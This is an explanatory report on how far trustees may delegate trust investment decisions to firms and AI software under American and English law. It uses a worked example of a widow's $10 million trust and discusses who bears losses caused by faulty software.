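# What trustees may automate and what they must decide themselves: AI systems in the investment of trust assets

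## What does a trustee decide, and what can a computer system do for a trustee?

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person, the trustee, holds and manages property for the benefit of another, the beneficiary. The person who creates the trust and supplies the property is the settlor. Families use trusts to support a surviving spouse or to keep money together for the next generation, and many charities and pension schemes hold their investments in a similar way. Much of a trustee's work is investing, and advisers, brokers and fund managers have long helped with it. Some of that help now comes from artificial intelligence (AI) software, which forecasts returns, recommends a mix of assets or places orders using a model that has learned from data. How much a trustee can leave to this software depends first on what the trustee owes the beneficiaries, and then on which decision the software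 makes or prepares.

### What a trustee owes

A trustee usually holds legal title to the trust property but does not own it in the ordinary sense. Under the definition in the United Kingdom's *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, which comes from an international convention, the assets are a fund separate from the trustee's own estate. The trustee has the power and the duty to manage that fund, and is accountable for it.

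The duty of loyalty requires a trustee to act solely in the interests of the beneficiaries. The *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute for the American states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, generally lets a beneficiary undo a trustee's purchase of trust property even if the trustee acted in good faith and paid a fair price. Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, called this "sole interest" rule unsound, while granting that lawyers widely regard it as the most fundamental rule of trust law. The duty matters for software because the people who design it may have interests of their own. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, Palkowski's law-review essay on AI and trustees, describes American regulators' worry that a firm may build its algorithms to raise its own revenue or to place its own products.

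Prudence means reasonable care, skill and caution. Courts following an 1830 Massachusetts case used to judge each investment by itself. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, replaced that approach. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995), a bill that reprints the model law with its official comments, explains that no type of asset is imprudent in itself and that a holding that would be reckless alone can be sensible alongside others. Courts therefore look at the whole portfolio, which in trust law means the entire trust estate, including any house or family company as well as listed securities. They also judge trustees by what they could have known at the time, so a loss does not prove a breach.

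Where a trust has several beneficiaries, the trustee must be impartial among them. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explained this as treating them equitably in light of the trust's purposes and terms, rather than equally, which makes it harder to compute. The classic difficulty arises when one person receives the income for life and others take the capital afterwards, because investments that pay well now often grow little, and vice versa. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of American law quoted by the law firm Stimmel Law, describes the two interests as "almost inherently in competition". A settlor can favor one beneficiary, for instance by giving priority to the current beneficiary's support and medical care, but the duty of impartiality still applies, according to a comment on a 2018 model act available from the Colorado Bar Association.

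CALI's textbook chapter *Duty of Impartiality* describes a 1945 New Jersey case that shows how this duty affects an investment decision. A trustee held tax-exempt bonds that it could sell for about $212,000 more than their face value, and it proposed to reinvest the money in government bonds paying 2%. The profit would have gone to capital. But the settlor's widow, then 87, and her daughter received the income, and their lawyers calculated that the widow would keep 58% less income after tax. One expert witness testified that he would sell if he considered only the people who would take the capital, but not if he considered all the beneficiaries. Both answers concerned the same bonds in the same market, so a better forecast would not have settled the matter.

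### A trust for a widow and her children

This report uses an invented trust of $10 million as a running example. A widow receives its income for life, and when she dies the capital goes to her children. The trustees have chosen a benchmark of 60% shares and 40% bonds, a reference portfolio against which they measure results and risk. The assumptions are round numbers to simplify the arithmetic. They exclude fees and taxes and are not forecasts.

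| | Shares | Bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark weight | 60% ($6 million) | 40% ($4 million) |
| Expected return a year | 7% | 4% |
| Part of that return paid as income | 2% (dividends) | 4% (all of it) |
| Volatility | 16% | 6% |
| Expected income in the first year | $120,000 | $160,000 |
| Expected growth in the first year | $300,000 | none |

At these weights, the widow can expect $280,000 of income in the first year and the capital should grow by $300,000, a total return of 5.8%. If the trustees move $1 million from shares to bonds, her expected income rises by $20,000 and the expected growth for her children falls by $50,000. She is better off, at least for now, although the total expected return is lower.

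Volatility is the standard deviation of a portfolio's yearly returns, or roughly how far a typical year's return lands from the average. For the benchmark it is about 10.4%. This is lower than 12%, the weighted average of 16% for shares and 6% for bonds, because shares and bonds do not have all their bad years together. Their correlation in this example is 0.2, on a scale from −1 for things that always move in opposite directions to 1 for things that move in step. Spreading money across assets that move differently lowers risk, and trust law ordinarily requires trustees to do it. Even so, if returns follow the usual bell curve, the trust will lose 4.6% or more in about one year in six.

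Tracking error is the standard deviation of the difference between a portfolio's return and its benchmark's. It is easy to confuse with volatility, but the two can move in opposite directions. If the trustees put the whole $10 million into cash, volatility would fall almost to zero, but tracking error would rise to about 10.4% because the benchmark's return would still vary. Tracking error measures only how much the difference in returns varies, so a portfolio that trailed its benchmark by exactly one percentage point every year would have a tracking error of zero.

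Drawdown is the fall in value from a peak to the following low. Suppose the trust grows from $10 million to $11 million and then falls to $8.8 million. The drawdown is 20%, although the trust is only 12% below its starting value.

### From the trust's purposes to a single order

The settlor sets the trust's purposes in the trust document. In this case, they are to support the widow and then to pass the capital to her children. The trustees turn those purposes into investment objectives, such as income that keeps up with prices and capital that keeps its buying power. They usually write the objectives into an investment policy statement, together with the permitted assets, the limits on risk and the benchmark.

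To set objectives, a trustee needs facts about people as well as markets. The comments that the Maine Legislature reprinted contrast a trust for an elderly widow of modest means, which can bear little risk, with one that accumulates wealth for a rich young heir. Under the Prudent Investor Act, the trustee must consider the beneficiaries' other resources, so far as the trustee knows them, and their need for ready cash. Whether the widow has her own pension matters a good deal, and market price data does not include that information.

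The trustees next set the long-term asset mix, which here is 60% shares and 40% bonds. They then choose managers, funds or individual securities, and someone has to decide the size and timing of each trade. Market movements then shift the portfolio away from its intended mix. If shares rise by a quarter while bonds stay flat, the trust will hold $7.5 million of shares and $4 million of bonds, or about 65% and 35%. Rebalancing to the original mix means selling $600,000 of shares and buying bonds with the proceeds. Throughout, the trustees must check that the investments still suit the trust and keep the beneficiaries reasonably informed.

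Guides for charitable foundations follow a similar order. *Principles of Investment Management* puts the objectives and a written policy first, then the amount that the fund may pay out each year, then the asset mix. A chart in NCFP's *Understanding Trustee Responsibilities and Duties* (1999) starts with spending policy and long-term allocation, then covers manager styles and the choice of managers and funds, and ends with the selection of securities. A foundation can set its payout separately from its asset mix, but in a family trust the widow receives whatever income the investments yield. Choosing the mix therefore also largely determines what she gets, unless local law lets the trustees reclassify some capital as income.

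Pension professionals sometimes draw a "fiduciary line" across this chain, a fiduciary being anyone who, like a trustee, must act for someone else's benefit. According to an account in the trade publication Benefits Canada, executing investments falls below the line, but the fiduciaries remain accountable for it. The line is useful but slightly too tidy. The New Jersey trustee wanted to know whether to sell some particular bonds, which looks like a question from the bottom of the chain, but the answer depended on what it owed to an 87-year-old woman and to the people who would receive the capital after her.

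### Taking advice, hiring a firm, letting software trade

The $600,000 sale of shares could come about in several ways, and "the trustee uses AI" could describe any of them.

In the simplest arrangement, the trustee consults software and then decides. A program reports that shares have drifted to 65% of the portfolio and recommends a sale, and the trustee considers the recommendation and decides whether to order it. Palkowski cites a 2014 Massachusetts decision in which the court observed that a trustee who receives investment advice need not follow it. Consulting is therefore different from handing over a function, and Greenleaf Trust's *Trustee’s Duty to Delegate* (2023) likewise cautions that some common steps trustees take with a portfolio are not delegation under the Prudent Investor Act. The distinction depends on the trustee actually deciding, which a trustee who approves every recommendation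 within seconds is not doing.

Alternatively, the trustee hands the management of all or part of the portfolio to a firm, and the firm uses software. The firm then decides whether to sell. It owes the trust reasonable care in keeping to the delegation terms, which state in writing what it may do, within what limits, and when it must refer back to the trustee. The trustee must take care in choosing the firm, setting those terms and reviewing the results, under legal rules that differ between countries. Trust lawyers call the firm the trustee's agent, but engineers use "agent" for a type of software, so "delegate" is the safer term.

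Software can also send the order to the market without anyone approving it. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) uses the term "autonomy depth" for the extent to which a system can act without human approval. This ranges from only writing summaries to starting trades or rebalancing a portfolio within preset constraints. Gong also distinguishes a proposal, which includes reasons and risk estimates, from the trade eventually made. Approvals, limits and supervisory checks come between the two, so systems that produce the same proposal can differ greatly in how fast it reaches the market and at what size. If no one approves each order, the preset limits have to stop any order that the approver would have stopped.

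These arrangements can overlap. A firm that a trustee hires may let its software trade unattended. A trustee may also run such software without hiring a firm to manage the money, in which case no investment manager owes the trust a duty of care.

### Fixed rules, trained models and AI agents

This report has so far used the word "software" for very different things. Gong divides financial automation into three generations by how much of the work the machine does.

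The oldest systems are fixed-rule programs. For the widow's trust, such a program might sell shares whenever they exceed 65% of the portfolio, to bring them back to 60%. Brokers use more elaborate rules to split a large order into small ones or to time its execution. A fixed-rule program does what its author wrote, even in circumstances the author never considered. A trustee can read the rule beforehand. The program is automation but not an AI system, because nothing in it has learned from data.

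Trained prediction models are AI systems that developers fit to past data. They produce forecasts, scores or recommendations, such as an estimate of next year's volatility or of the chance that a borrower will default. In Gong's account of this generation of systems, people still gathered the context, checked the constraints and decided whether to act on the output. The typical dangers are overfitting, where a model has learned accidental patterns in past data that will not recur, and the difficulty of explaining why a model gave a particular answer.

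An AI agent, the newest of these, takes several steps by itself and uses tools such as data feeds or order entry. The current designs rely on large language models, which process and produce text, usually in combination with older components. Gong splits such a system into four layers, and it helps to follow the $600,000 sale through them:

1. The data layer collects prices, news, company filings and the trust's own holdings, and controls which of these the system may use.
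2. In the reasoning layer, a language model interprets the text, statistical models forecast returns and risk, and an optimiser turns the forecasts into a feasible portfolio.
3. The strategy layer produces a proposal: sell $600,000 of shares and buy bonds, with an estimate of the risk and an explanation.
4. The execution layer connects the proposal to the order system. Approval steps, position limits, an audit log and an emergency stop belong here.

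An agent therefore does work that people used to do between the forecast and the order, which creates risks that a forecasting model alone does not. Gong names loss of control and the possibility that similar agents at many institutions will act alike. Gong also argues that most financial agents in use have "bounded autonomy", meaning that they act within preset limits and people handle the exceptions. That is plausible, but it is a judgement in a largely conceptual paper rather than a count of systems.

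In practice, one firm may combine different generations of systems, using an AI agent for proposals, a trained model for forecasts and a fixed-rule program for execution. A trustee cannot judge how much freedom a system has by how sophisticated it is. A ten-line rebalancing rule can trade for years without anyone approving an order, while an elaborate AI agent may only draft a memo for the trustees' next meeting.

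## Which investment powers does the law let trustees hand over?

For most of the twentieth century, an American trustee who let someone else choose the trust's investments was in breach of trust unless the trust document allowed it. Today a trustee can hand that choice to a professional and, with enough care, avoid liability for the professional's mistakes. English law made a similar change in 2000. Neither reform listed the investment decisions that trustees must make themselves, so part of the answer has to be inferred from the statutes.

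### The old rule and the case against it

In 1959 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, issued the Restatement (Second) of Trusts. It repeated a rule from the 1935 first edition that a trustee had to do in person whatever the law could reasonably require them to do in person. The rule is nearly circular, but an official comment applied it to investing without qualification: "A trustee cannot properly delegate to another power to select investments."

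Elsewhere the rule was hard to apply. Nobody expected the trustee of a family house to paint it personally, and trustees had long employed lawyers, accountants and brokers. Lawyers tried to separate "ministerial" tasks, which a trustee could delegate, from "discretionary" ones, but even a house painter uses some discretion. The 1959 text admitted that no clear line had been found and instead listed factors to consider, including the amount of discretion, the value of the property, and whether the task needed professional skill that the trustee lacked. The last factor would seem to favor hiring an investment manager, which the same text prohibited.

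Langbein (1994), in *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law*, considered the purposes that the rule against delegation might serve and found one of them sound. A trustee needs a court's permission to resign, and the process gives the beneficiaries notice and usually a set of accounts. A trustee who could delegate the whole trust could install a successor without going through that process. Langbein therefore accepted the ban on handing over the entire office, but he saw no reason for it to stop a trustee from hiring an expert for one function.

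Langbein found the other suggested purposes of the rule against delegation less convincing. One was to protect the settlor's choice of a trustee for personal qualities that no substitute has. Langbein replied that people may prefer one surgeon to another but seldom refuse the operation if that surgeon is away, and that a settlor who insists on one person can write that into the trust document. Another was to stop the trust from paying twice for investment management. Langbein thought the rule instead caused double payment. Trustees could take advice as long as they formed an independent judgement about it, so they paid an adviser and then made the decision themselves only as a formality. In an earlier article, he and Richard Posner had said that a trustee who routinely follows an adviser's recommendations is in reality delegating.

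Langbein also argued that the rule against delegation belonged to a time when trusts mostly held family land, which needed little management. A portfolio of securities requires expertise that ordinary trustees can't be expected to have. In his view, trustees would seek professional help whatever the law said, and the rule led lawyers to dispute whether the trustee had exercised independent judgement, when it would have been more useful to examine how carefully the trustee chose, instructed and monitored the professional.

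Langbein's article is partly advocacy, because he wrote it while drafting the statute that would replace the rule against delegation. He offered no data on whether beneficiaries did better when trustees delegated. His best evidence is that people with good lawyers had already abandoned the rule. Standard trust documents authorized delegation, and legislators had made exceptions for charities in 1972 and for pension plans in 1974. A model act of 1964, which sixteen mostly small states adopted, even let trustees act on an adviser's recommendation without investigating it themselves. The ban still caught mainly families with bad lawyers or none, and Langbein described the reforms as "directed as much to candor as to substance".

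He expected that making investing easier to hand over would lead more relatives and family lawyers who knew little about it to agree to become trustees. They would still have to choose and supervise a professional whose work they could not do themselves, and they would be judged under the new law on how well they did so.

### The reversal

The Restatement (Third) of 1992 kept the duty to perform the trusteeship personally but added an exception that lets a trustee delegate as a prudent person would. This exception is wide enough to reverse the old rule, since trustees may now delegate even tasks that need judgement or discretion. A trustee may even have a duty to delegate, and a court can find that a trustee who imprudently fails to do so has abused their discretion. A relative who picks shares for the widow's $10 million trust without the skill to do so could be at fault for not hiring anyone.

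The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 turned this approach into a model statute, with Langbein as the drafting committee's reporter. Colorado adopted it in 1995, and the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Delegation of investment and management functions* reproduces section 9 of the model act with its official comment.

### Section 9, clause by clause

Subsection (a) lets a trustee delegate investment and management functions that "a prudent trustee of comparable skills" could properly delegate in the circumstances. It does not list permitted or forbidden functions. Because the test refers to trustees of comparable skills, the answer can depend on who the trustee is. A retired teacher who is sole trustee of the widow's trust could easily justify hiring a manager for the whole portfolio, but a bank with its own investment department might have to explain why it was paying an outsider.

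Some states dropped or changed this comparison. The Massachusetts General Court allows a trustee to delegate "if it is prudent to do so", and *Section 16052* of the California Probate Code (2023) has similar wording. The Arizona Legislature replaced the prudent trustee with a prudent investor of comparable skills. These differences could matter in close cases, but under every version the trustee has to show that the decision to delegate was sensible.

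The rest of subsection (a) requires reasonable care, skill and caution at three stages.

- **Selecting the delegate.** The statute does not limit the choice to banks, registered advisers or any other class of firm. The comment explains the danger plainly enough: a trustee may hand the money to "a knave or an incompetent".
- **Setting the scope and terms.** These must be consistent with the purposes and terms of the trust. If the widow's trustees told a firm simply to maximize expected return, on the example's figures it would buy only shares. The expected return would rise from 5.8% to 7%, but the widow's expected income would fall from $280,000 to $200,000. The firm would have followed its instructions, and the fault would lie with the trustees who wrote them.
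- **Reviewing the delegate's actions.** The trustee must do this periodically, checking both performance and compliance with the terms. A good return does not settle the matter if the firm broke its limits to earn it. The section sets no interval.

According to the comment, a trustee could not prudently sign a contract that leaves the trust without recourse against reckless mismanagement, and a trustee whose own fee already covers investing should ordinarily lower it after hiring someone else to do the work. If the widow's trustee charges $100,000 a year for a service that includes managing the portfolio, then hires a firm to manage it for $50,000, the beneficiaries will pay twice for the same work unless the trustee's fee comes down.

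Under subsection (b), the delegate owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to comply with the terms of the delegation, so the drafting of those terms matters. If the trustees never mention that the widow needs cash each quarter, a firm that buys assets it cannot sell for five years may still have complied. The trust would then have a weak claim under subsection (b), and the beneficiaries would have to seek compensation from the trustees.

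Under subsection (c), a trustee who has taken the required care is not liable for the delegate's decisions or actions. In 1927, a Washington court had treated a trustee who delegated as the guarantor of any loss, even one the delegation did not cause. Beneficiaries still have a remedy under the new rule, because the trustee can enforce the terms of the delegation against the delegate, and a delegate who accepts the work submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts under subsection (d). This arrangement requires a delegate who can owe a duty and appear in court. Whether software could ever be such a delegate is a separate question.

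All of this is default law. Under the bill that the Maine Legislature considered, the trust document can expand, restrict or eliminate the prudent investor rule, and trustees are protected to the extent that they reasonably rely on the document. The settlor of the widow's trust could have required the trustees to choose every investment themselves.

### Who sets the objectives under American trust law?

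Section 9 does not mention investment objectives. The drafters' comment covers the old rule, the contract terms and the costs, but not who should decide what the portfolio is for.

The 1992 Restatement's prudent investor rule requires the trustee to treat each investment as part of an overall strategy with "risk and return objectives reasonably suitable to the trust". Its delegation rule starts from the trustee's duty to act personally. Together, the two rules suggest that a trustee should at least settle the objectives before handing over the portfolio, but neither states this explicitly.

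Section 9 supports the same inference. The trustee must set the scope and terms of the delegation to fit the trust's purposes, and can hardly do that without a view on how much income the widow needs and how much risk her children's capital can bear. A trustee with no investment experience could sensibly ask a firm to propose objectives and a strategy. But if the trustee signed the proposal without considering it, it would be hard to argue that they had used care in setting the terms.

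Section 9 does not require any of this to be in writing, either in an investment policy or in a contract. But a written policy is good evidence that the trustee thought about the terms, and without one it is difficult to check whether a firm has complied.

### England: a list of reserved functions and a compulsory policy

According to the British government's *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes*, trustees in England before the reform could employ agents for tasks that involved no discretion, but as a body they could not delegate the selection of investments unless the trust document expressly allowed it. The notes quote the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law, as warning that this prohibition might force trustees to commit breaches of trust in order to run their trusts effectively. Langbein credited England and the Commonwealth countries with having largely rid themselves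 of the nondelegation rule decades before, but the notes are the better guide to English law just before the reform.

The Law Commission proposed to replace the old distinction with one between administrative powers, which trustees could delegate, and distributive powers, which they could not. Investing fell on the administrative side. Section 11 of the *Trustee Act 2000* accordingly lets trustees of a private trust authorize a person to carry out any of their functions except these:

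- deciding whether or how to distribute the trust's assets
- deciding whether fees and other payments should come out of income or capital
- appointing a trustee
- using a power from another statute or the trust document to delegate functions or to appoint a nominee or custodian, meaning someone who holds the trust's assets or keeps them safe.

For charities, Parliament instead listed what trustees may delegate. The list includes carrying out decisions the trustees have already taken, investing, and raising funds by means other than a trade integral to the charity's purpose, but not handing out the charity's money.

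Section 11 does not expressly require trustees of private trusts to set investment objectives or choose the asset mix themselves. This is odd, because they must decide for themselves whether a manager's $50,000 fee comes out of the widow's income or her children's capital, and the asset mix can matter much more to her. In the example, her expected income in the first year is $200,000 if the trust holds only shares and $400,000 if it holds only bonds. One could argue that the mix affects "distribution", since it largely determines what she receives, but this argument is difficult to make because the Law Commission classifies investment as administrative.

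Section 15 provides the missing protection when trustees delegate asset management. They must first prepare a policy statement that gives guidance on how the delegate should exercise the functions, framed with a view to the best interests of the trust. Their agreement with the delegate must bind the delegate to secure compliance with the statement, including any later revision. Both the statement and the agreement must be in writing or evidenced in writing.

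According to the *Explanatory Notes*, trustees who delegate investment must first agree the trust's investment objectives with the delegate. The agreement may cover the trust's need for ready cash, the balance between capital growth and income, and ethical considerations. For the widow's trust, the balance between growth and income is the decision missing from section 11's list. Section 15 therefore presupposes that the trustees have decided on their objectives before the delegate starts investing.

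How much the trustees must decide is less clear. The statement can take any form, so long as it records their policy. One that let the manager choose freely between shares and bonds might be valid in form, but the trustees' duty of care extends to preparing the statement, and a court could well find that it did not properly serve the interests of the widow, her children or both. Section 15 does not stop an adviser from preparing a first draft, but the trustees must consider the policy and adopt it as their own.

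Trustees who take advice but make the investment decisions themselves need no policy statement. A trustee could therefore approve each trade that software recommends and never write down what the portfolio is meant to achieve. If the trustee approves the trades without considering them, this is Langbein's disguised delegation, with the added disadvantage that there is no written policy.

### Who may act, on what terms, and who checks

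Section 11 allows trustees to authorize "any person", with few restrictions. They may appoint one of themselves, but not a beneficiary, so they cannot use section 11 to appoint one of the widow's children, even one who is a professional fund manager. Two delegates can share the same function only if they exercise it jointly.

A delegate takes on the specific duties attached to the function, so someone who invests for the trust must observe the statutory investment criteria as the trustees would. The trustees' duty of care under the *Trustee Act 2000* does not extend to the delegate, who owes them a separate duty under the general law of agency.

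Section 14 restricts terms that let the delegate appoint a substitute, limit the delegate's liability, or let the delegate act despite a possible conflict of interest. Trustees may agree to them only where this is reasonably necessary. The *Explanatory Notes* acknowledge that fund managers' standard contracts generally include limits on liability and permission to act despite conflicts, so an outright ban would have made the power to hire a manager almost worthless. The American comment is more firmly worded on clauses that excuse a manager, but it is directed at reckless or wilful wrongdoing, so the two positions are probably closer in practice than they look.

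While a delegate is acting, section 22 requires the trustees to keep the arrangement and its operation under review. When circumstances call for it, they must consider whether to intervene, for instance by giving directions or ending the appointment, and they must intervene if they conclude that they should. For asset management, they must also assess whether the delegate is complying with the policy statement and whether the statement needs revision. If the widow moves into a nursing home and needs more cash, the policy may no longer suit the trust, even if the firm complies with it fully. The Act sets no timetable for these reviews.

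Under section 23, trustees who took proper care in making and reviewing the arrangements are not liable for the delegate's acts or defaults. This rule is stricter on trustees than the law it replaced, under which a court would seldom hold them liable for an agent's conduct unless they had knowingly or recklessly failed in their duty.

Trustees who delegate something on the reserved list are still liable for any resulting loss, but section 24 keeps the appointment valid. Outsiders can therefore deal with the delegate without investigating the trustees' powers, and the law does not block an improper delegation when it happens. If trustees let a firm decide how much capital to pay out, the beneficiaries would have to rely on a claim afterwards, possibly against the firm as well as the trustees.

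### Pension trustees in Britain

Trustees of occupational pension schemes cannot use the *Trustee Act 2000* to delegate investment functions. Their powers come from the *Pensions Act 1995*, which lets them delegate more but sets stricter requirements for who they may delegate to.

Section 34 allows trustees to delegate "any discretion" to make "any decision about investments" to a fund manager who can lawfully take such decisions under the financial services legislation, generally one with regulatory authorization or an exemption. The Act allows only narrow exceptions to this route. An individual trustee can delegate by power of attorney for up to twelve months, and a board can let two or more of its members decide. The board can also appoint an unauthorized manager for work that is not a regulated activity, but it is then liable for the manager's defaults as if they were its own, subject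 to any exclusion that the Act permits.

Trustees who delegate to a qualifying manager are not responsible for the manager's defaults if they took all reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the manager has appropriate knowledge and experience, is doing the work competently, and is complying with the statutory rules on choosing investments. The Pensions Regulator, in its *Investment guide for DC pension schemes* (2016), nevertheless told trustee boards that they retain ultimate responsibility for a scheme's investments. The two positions are compatible because trustees who are not liable for a manager's bad trade can still be accountable for the arrangement that led to it.

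The wording of section 34 covers much more than individual trades. *Guidance on activities related to pension schemes* (2024), from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, lists decisions about the proportions of different investments, the balance between income and growth, and the appointment of fund managers. At least the first two are decisions about investments in the ordinary sense. If section 34 were the only rule, trustees could apparently delegate investment strategy as well as trading.

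By contrast, section 35, in the part of the Act on occupational pensions, requires trustees to ensure that a written statement of investment principles is prepared and maintained. Trustees who fail to take all reasonable steps to do so face penalties. Under *The Occupational Pension Schemes (Investment) Regulations 2005*, the statement must cover the trustees' policies on the kinds of investments, the balance between them, how risk is measured and managed, the expected return, and the sale of investments. It must also explain how the trustees' arrangement with an asset manager encourages the manager to follow those policies, or why it does not.

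Before preparing or revising the statement, the trustees must take written advice from someone qualified and consult the employer, but section 35 forbids any requirement that the employer consent to an investment. The trustees must review the statement at least every three years and without delay after a significant change in policy. The 2000 Act sets no such timetable for family trustees.

A statement of investment principles sets out a pension scheme's investment strategy, including its objectives, according to The Pensions Regulator's *Statements of investment principles* (2024). Trust-based schemes with 100 or more members must have one, and the regulator recommends something similar for the rest. A private trust needs a policy statement only if its trustees delegate, but a large pension scheme needs a statement of investment principles even if its trustees make every permissible decision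 themselves.

The law firm Burness Paull's *Pension Schemes Bill receives Royal Assent* (2026) reports that the Pension Schemes Act 2026 gives the government a reserve power to set asset-allocation targets for the main default funds of certain workplace schemes (the funds that hold members' savings unless the members choose something else). The government cannot use the power before 2028, and the power is subject to a cap and other restrictions. If the government does use it, it will set part of the affected schemes' asset mix, and trustees will be unable to decide that part themselves or delegate it. Another law firm, CMS, reported that the House of Lords defeated a plan for statutory guidance on trustees' investment duties, though a working group appears likely to draft guidance anyway.

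### American pension plans under ERISA

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private-sector pension plans in the United States. With some exceptions, such as insurance contracts, it requires a plan's assets to be held in trust, but it does not require one trustee to do everything. Langbein explained that a large plan needs people to calculate benefits, keep assets safe and manage portfolios, and that no single body has an advantage in all three.

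Section 402 of the statute requires a written plan document that provides for at least one "named fiduciary", a person or body with authority to control and manage the plan. The plan may allow a named fiduciary who controls its assets to appoint one or more investment managers. Section 403 then permits the plan to delegate to them the authority to manage, acquire or dispose of assets. Under section 3(38), an investment manager must be a registered investment adviser, a bank or an insurance company, and must acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary of the plan.

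This rule limits the choice of delegate more than section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, which leaves that choice to the trustee's prudence. Like the British pension rule, it makes the manager's legal status a condition of the ordinary route to delegation. A firm that qualifies may use any forecasting software, but the firm remains the investment manager.

After a valid appointment, the plan's trustee is generally not liable for the investment manager's acts. The people who made the appointment must still choose the manager carefully and monitor the manager's work. Langbein cites a 1988 decision in which a federal court found trustees imprudent in selecting an investment adviser. The old trust rule barred trustees from delegating discretionary powers, but ERISA instead extends fiduciary liability to everyone who exercises discretion over plan assets, including those who receive it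 by delegation.

ERISA does not expressly require a written investment policy statement. The plan document must be in writing and must provide a procedure for establishing and carrying out a funding policy consistent with the plan's objectives. A funding policy covers how the plan will pay for its promised benefits. It may shape the investments, but it need not set a benchmark, permitted assets or limits on risk. Fiduciaries commonly adopt an investment policy anyway, because it helps them show prudence and gives the manager specific guidelines to follow.

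### What each regime hands over and keeps

The table covers the default rules. It separates what the statute expressly assigns to trustees or other fiduciaries from what it assigns only by implication, because trustees drafting delegation terms can cite a section number for an express assignment but will need an argument for an implied one.

| Regime | What trustees may hand over | What it reserves expressly | What it reserves by implication | Is a written investment policy compulsory? |
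|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Prudent Investor Act, section 9 | Investment and management functions that a prudent trustee of comparable skills could delegate | Choosing the delegate, setting the scope and terms, reviewing the work | Investment objectives, because the terms must fit the trust's purposes | No |
| *Trustee Act 2000*, private trusts | Everything outside the reserved list, including asset management | Distributions, charging payments to income or capital, appointing trustees, certain powers to delegate or appoint; reviewing the delegate | Investment objectives, because the trustees must prepare the policy statement | Yes, if the trustees delegate asset management; no, if they only take advice |
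| *Pensions Act 1995* | Any investment discretion, normally to a fund manager who may lawfully exercise it | Securing and reviewing the statement of investment principles | Objectives and broad strategy, because the statement must record the trustees' own policies | Yes, for trust-based schemes with 100 or more members, with or without delegation |
| ERISA | Managing, acquiring and disposing of plan assets, to a qualifying investment manager | Appointing the manager, which falls to a named fiduciary | Setting the manager's objectives and monitoring the results, as part of prudent appointment | No express requirement; the plan document must be in writing and provide a procedure for a funding policy |

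## Can an AI system be the trustee's delegate, and who answers for its losses?

Section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act calls the trustee's delegate an "agent" without defining the word. A trustee who delegates with care is not liable for the agent's mistakes, so it matters whether a computer program can be an agent. The better view, in both the United States and England, is that it can't. Somebody else must then answer for what the program does, and who that is depends on who runs it and what the trustees have signed.

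### The case for software as an agent

Palkowski concluded in 2026 that an AI system can probably act as an investment agent under the Act, if the trustee investigates the system, sets limits on it and keeps it under review. The Act does not require an agent to hold any qualification, and it focuses on how the trustee chooses the agent, sets the terms and reviews the work. In 2005 a Pennsylvania court said that fiduciaries who perform those three tasks are not responsible for the agent's investment decisions, and in 2006 an Ohio appeal court made the same tasks the test for delegation. Palkowski also found no state or federal statute that categorically bars AI systems from that role.

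Most of Palkowski's practical advice is sound whatever the legal status of software. A trustee should look into a system's data sources, past results and risk controls, and Palkowski accepts that an opaque system makes it harder to show that the trustee chose carefully. But the lack of a statutory prohibition is weak evidence that software can be an investment agent, because statutes don't list everything that cannot be one.

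The Act also regulates the agent, who owes the trust reasonable care under subsection (b) and submits to the state's courts under subsection (d). Palkowski mentions the duty of care but does not explain how a program could owe it. A program cannot accept an appointment or own money, and a court cannot order it to pay compensation. His conclusion is also ambiguous, because it calls AI systems permissible agents that serve as "tools of delegated investment management". Careful trustees are not liable for an agent's mistakes, but a tool's mistakes are part of their own conduct.

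His argument works better if the agent is the company that supplies the software, because a company can owe a duty and appear in court. If the company agrees to manage the trust's portfolio, the arrangement is ordinary delegation, however much of the work its software does. A company that only licenses its software to the trustees has not agreed to manage the portfolio.

### Who pays for a $400,000 mistake?

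Suppose the trustees of the widow's $10 million trust cap shares at 65% of the portfolio. A software fault raises the proportion to 85%, and share prices then fall by a fifth while bonds stay flat. The trust loses $1.7 million. If the system had kept to the cap, the trust would have lost $1.3 million, so the fault cost $400,000. Suppose, too, the trustees took reasonable care throughout.

If the trustees had hired a firm whose software had the fault, subsection (c) would protect them. The trust could claim the $400,000 from the firm, which owed the trust a duty to take reasonable care to comply with the terms of the delegation. The firm might have a defense, but it would have assets and probably insurance, and a court could make it pay.

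If the software were the delegate, subsection (c) would still protect the trustees, but the trust's only claim under section 9 would be against a computer program, so the widow and her children would bear the loss. Section 9 makes sense as an exchange in which the beneficiaries lose a claim against careful trustees and the trust gains one against the delegate. With software as the delegate, the beneficiaries would get nothing in return. This is a strong reason to read "agent" as someone who can owe the duty in subsection (b), although Palkowski cites no court that has ruled on the point.

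If the software is a tool, the trustees themselves bought too many shares, and subsection (c) does not protect them. They are not automatically liable, because liability under the prudent investor rule depends on their conduct, not the result. They might persuade a court that they had tested the system properly and checked the holdings often enough. That defense would be much weaker if the settlor had written the 65% cap into the trust document, since trustees who make an investment the trust forbids are normally in breach however careful they were.

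### Brown's line between operational and discretionary work

Brown's *AI and trusteeship* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for English law. He accepts that an AI system may function as the trustee's "de facto agent", but says the law assumes that delegates are legal persons who can bear responsibility. He therefore concludes that an AI system may perform operational tasks, such as keeping records and monitoring investments, but cannot hold or exercise a trustee's discretion.

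An AI system cannot be the trustees' delegate under section 11 of the *Trustee Act 2000*, which lets trustees authorize "any person". That can include a company but not a program. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Under the statement, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), AI has no legal personality. Nobody can therefore be vicariously liable for an AI system in the way that an employer is for an employee. A claimant has to find a person or company that broke a contract, was careless, or is liable on some other ground. The statement does not bind the courts, but Enyo Law expects it to influence them.

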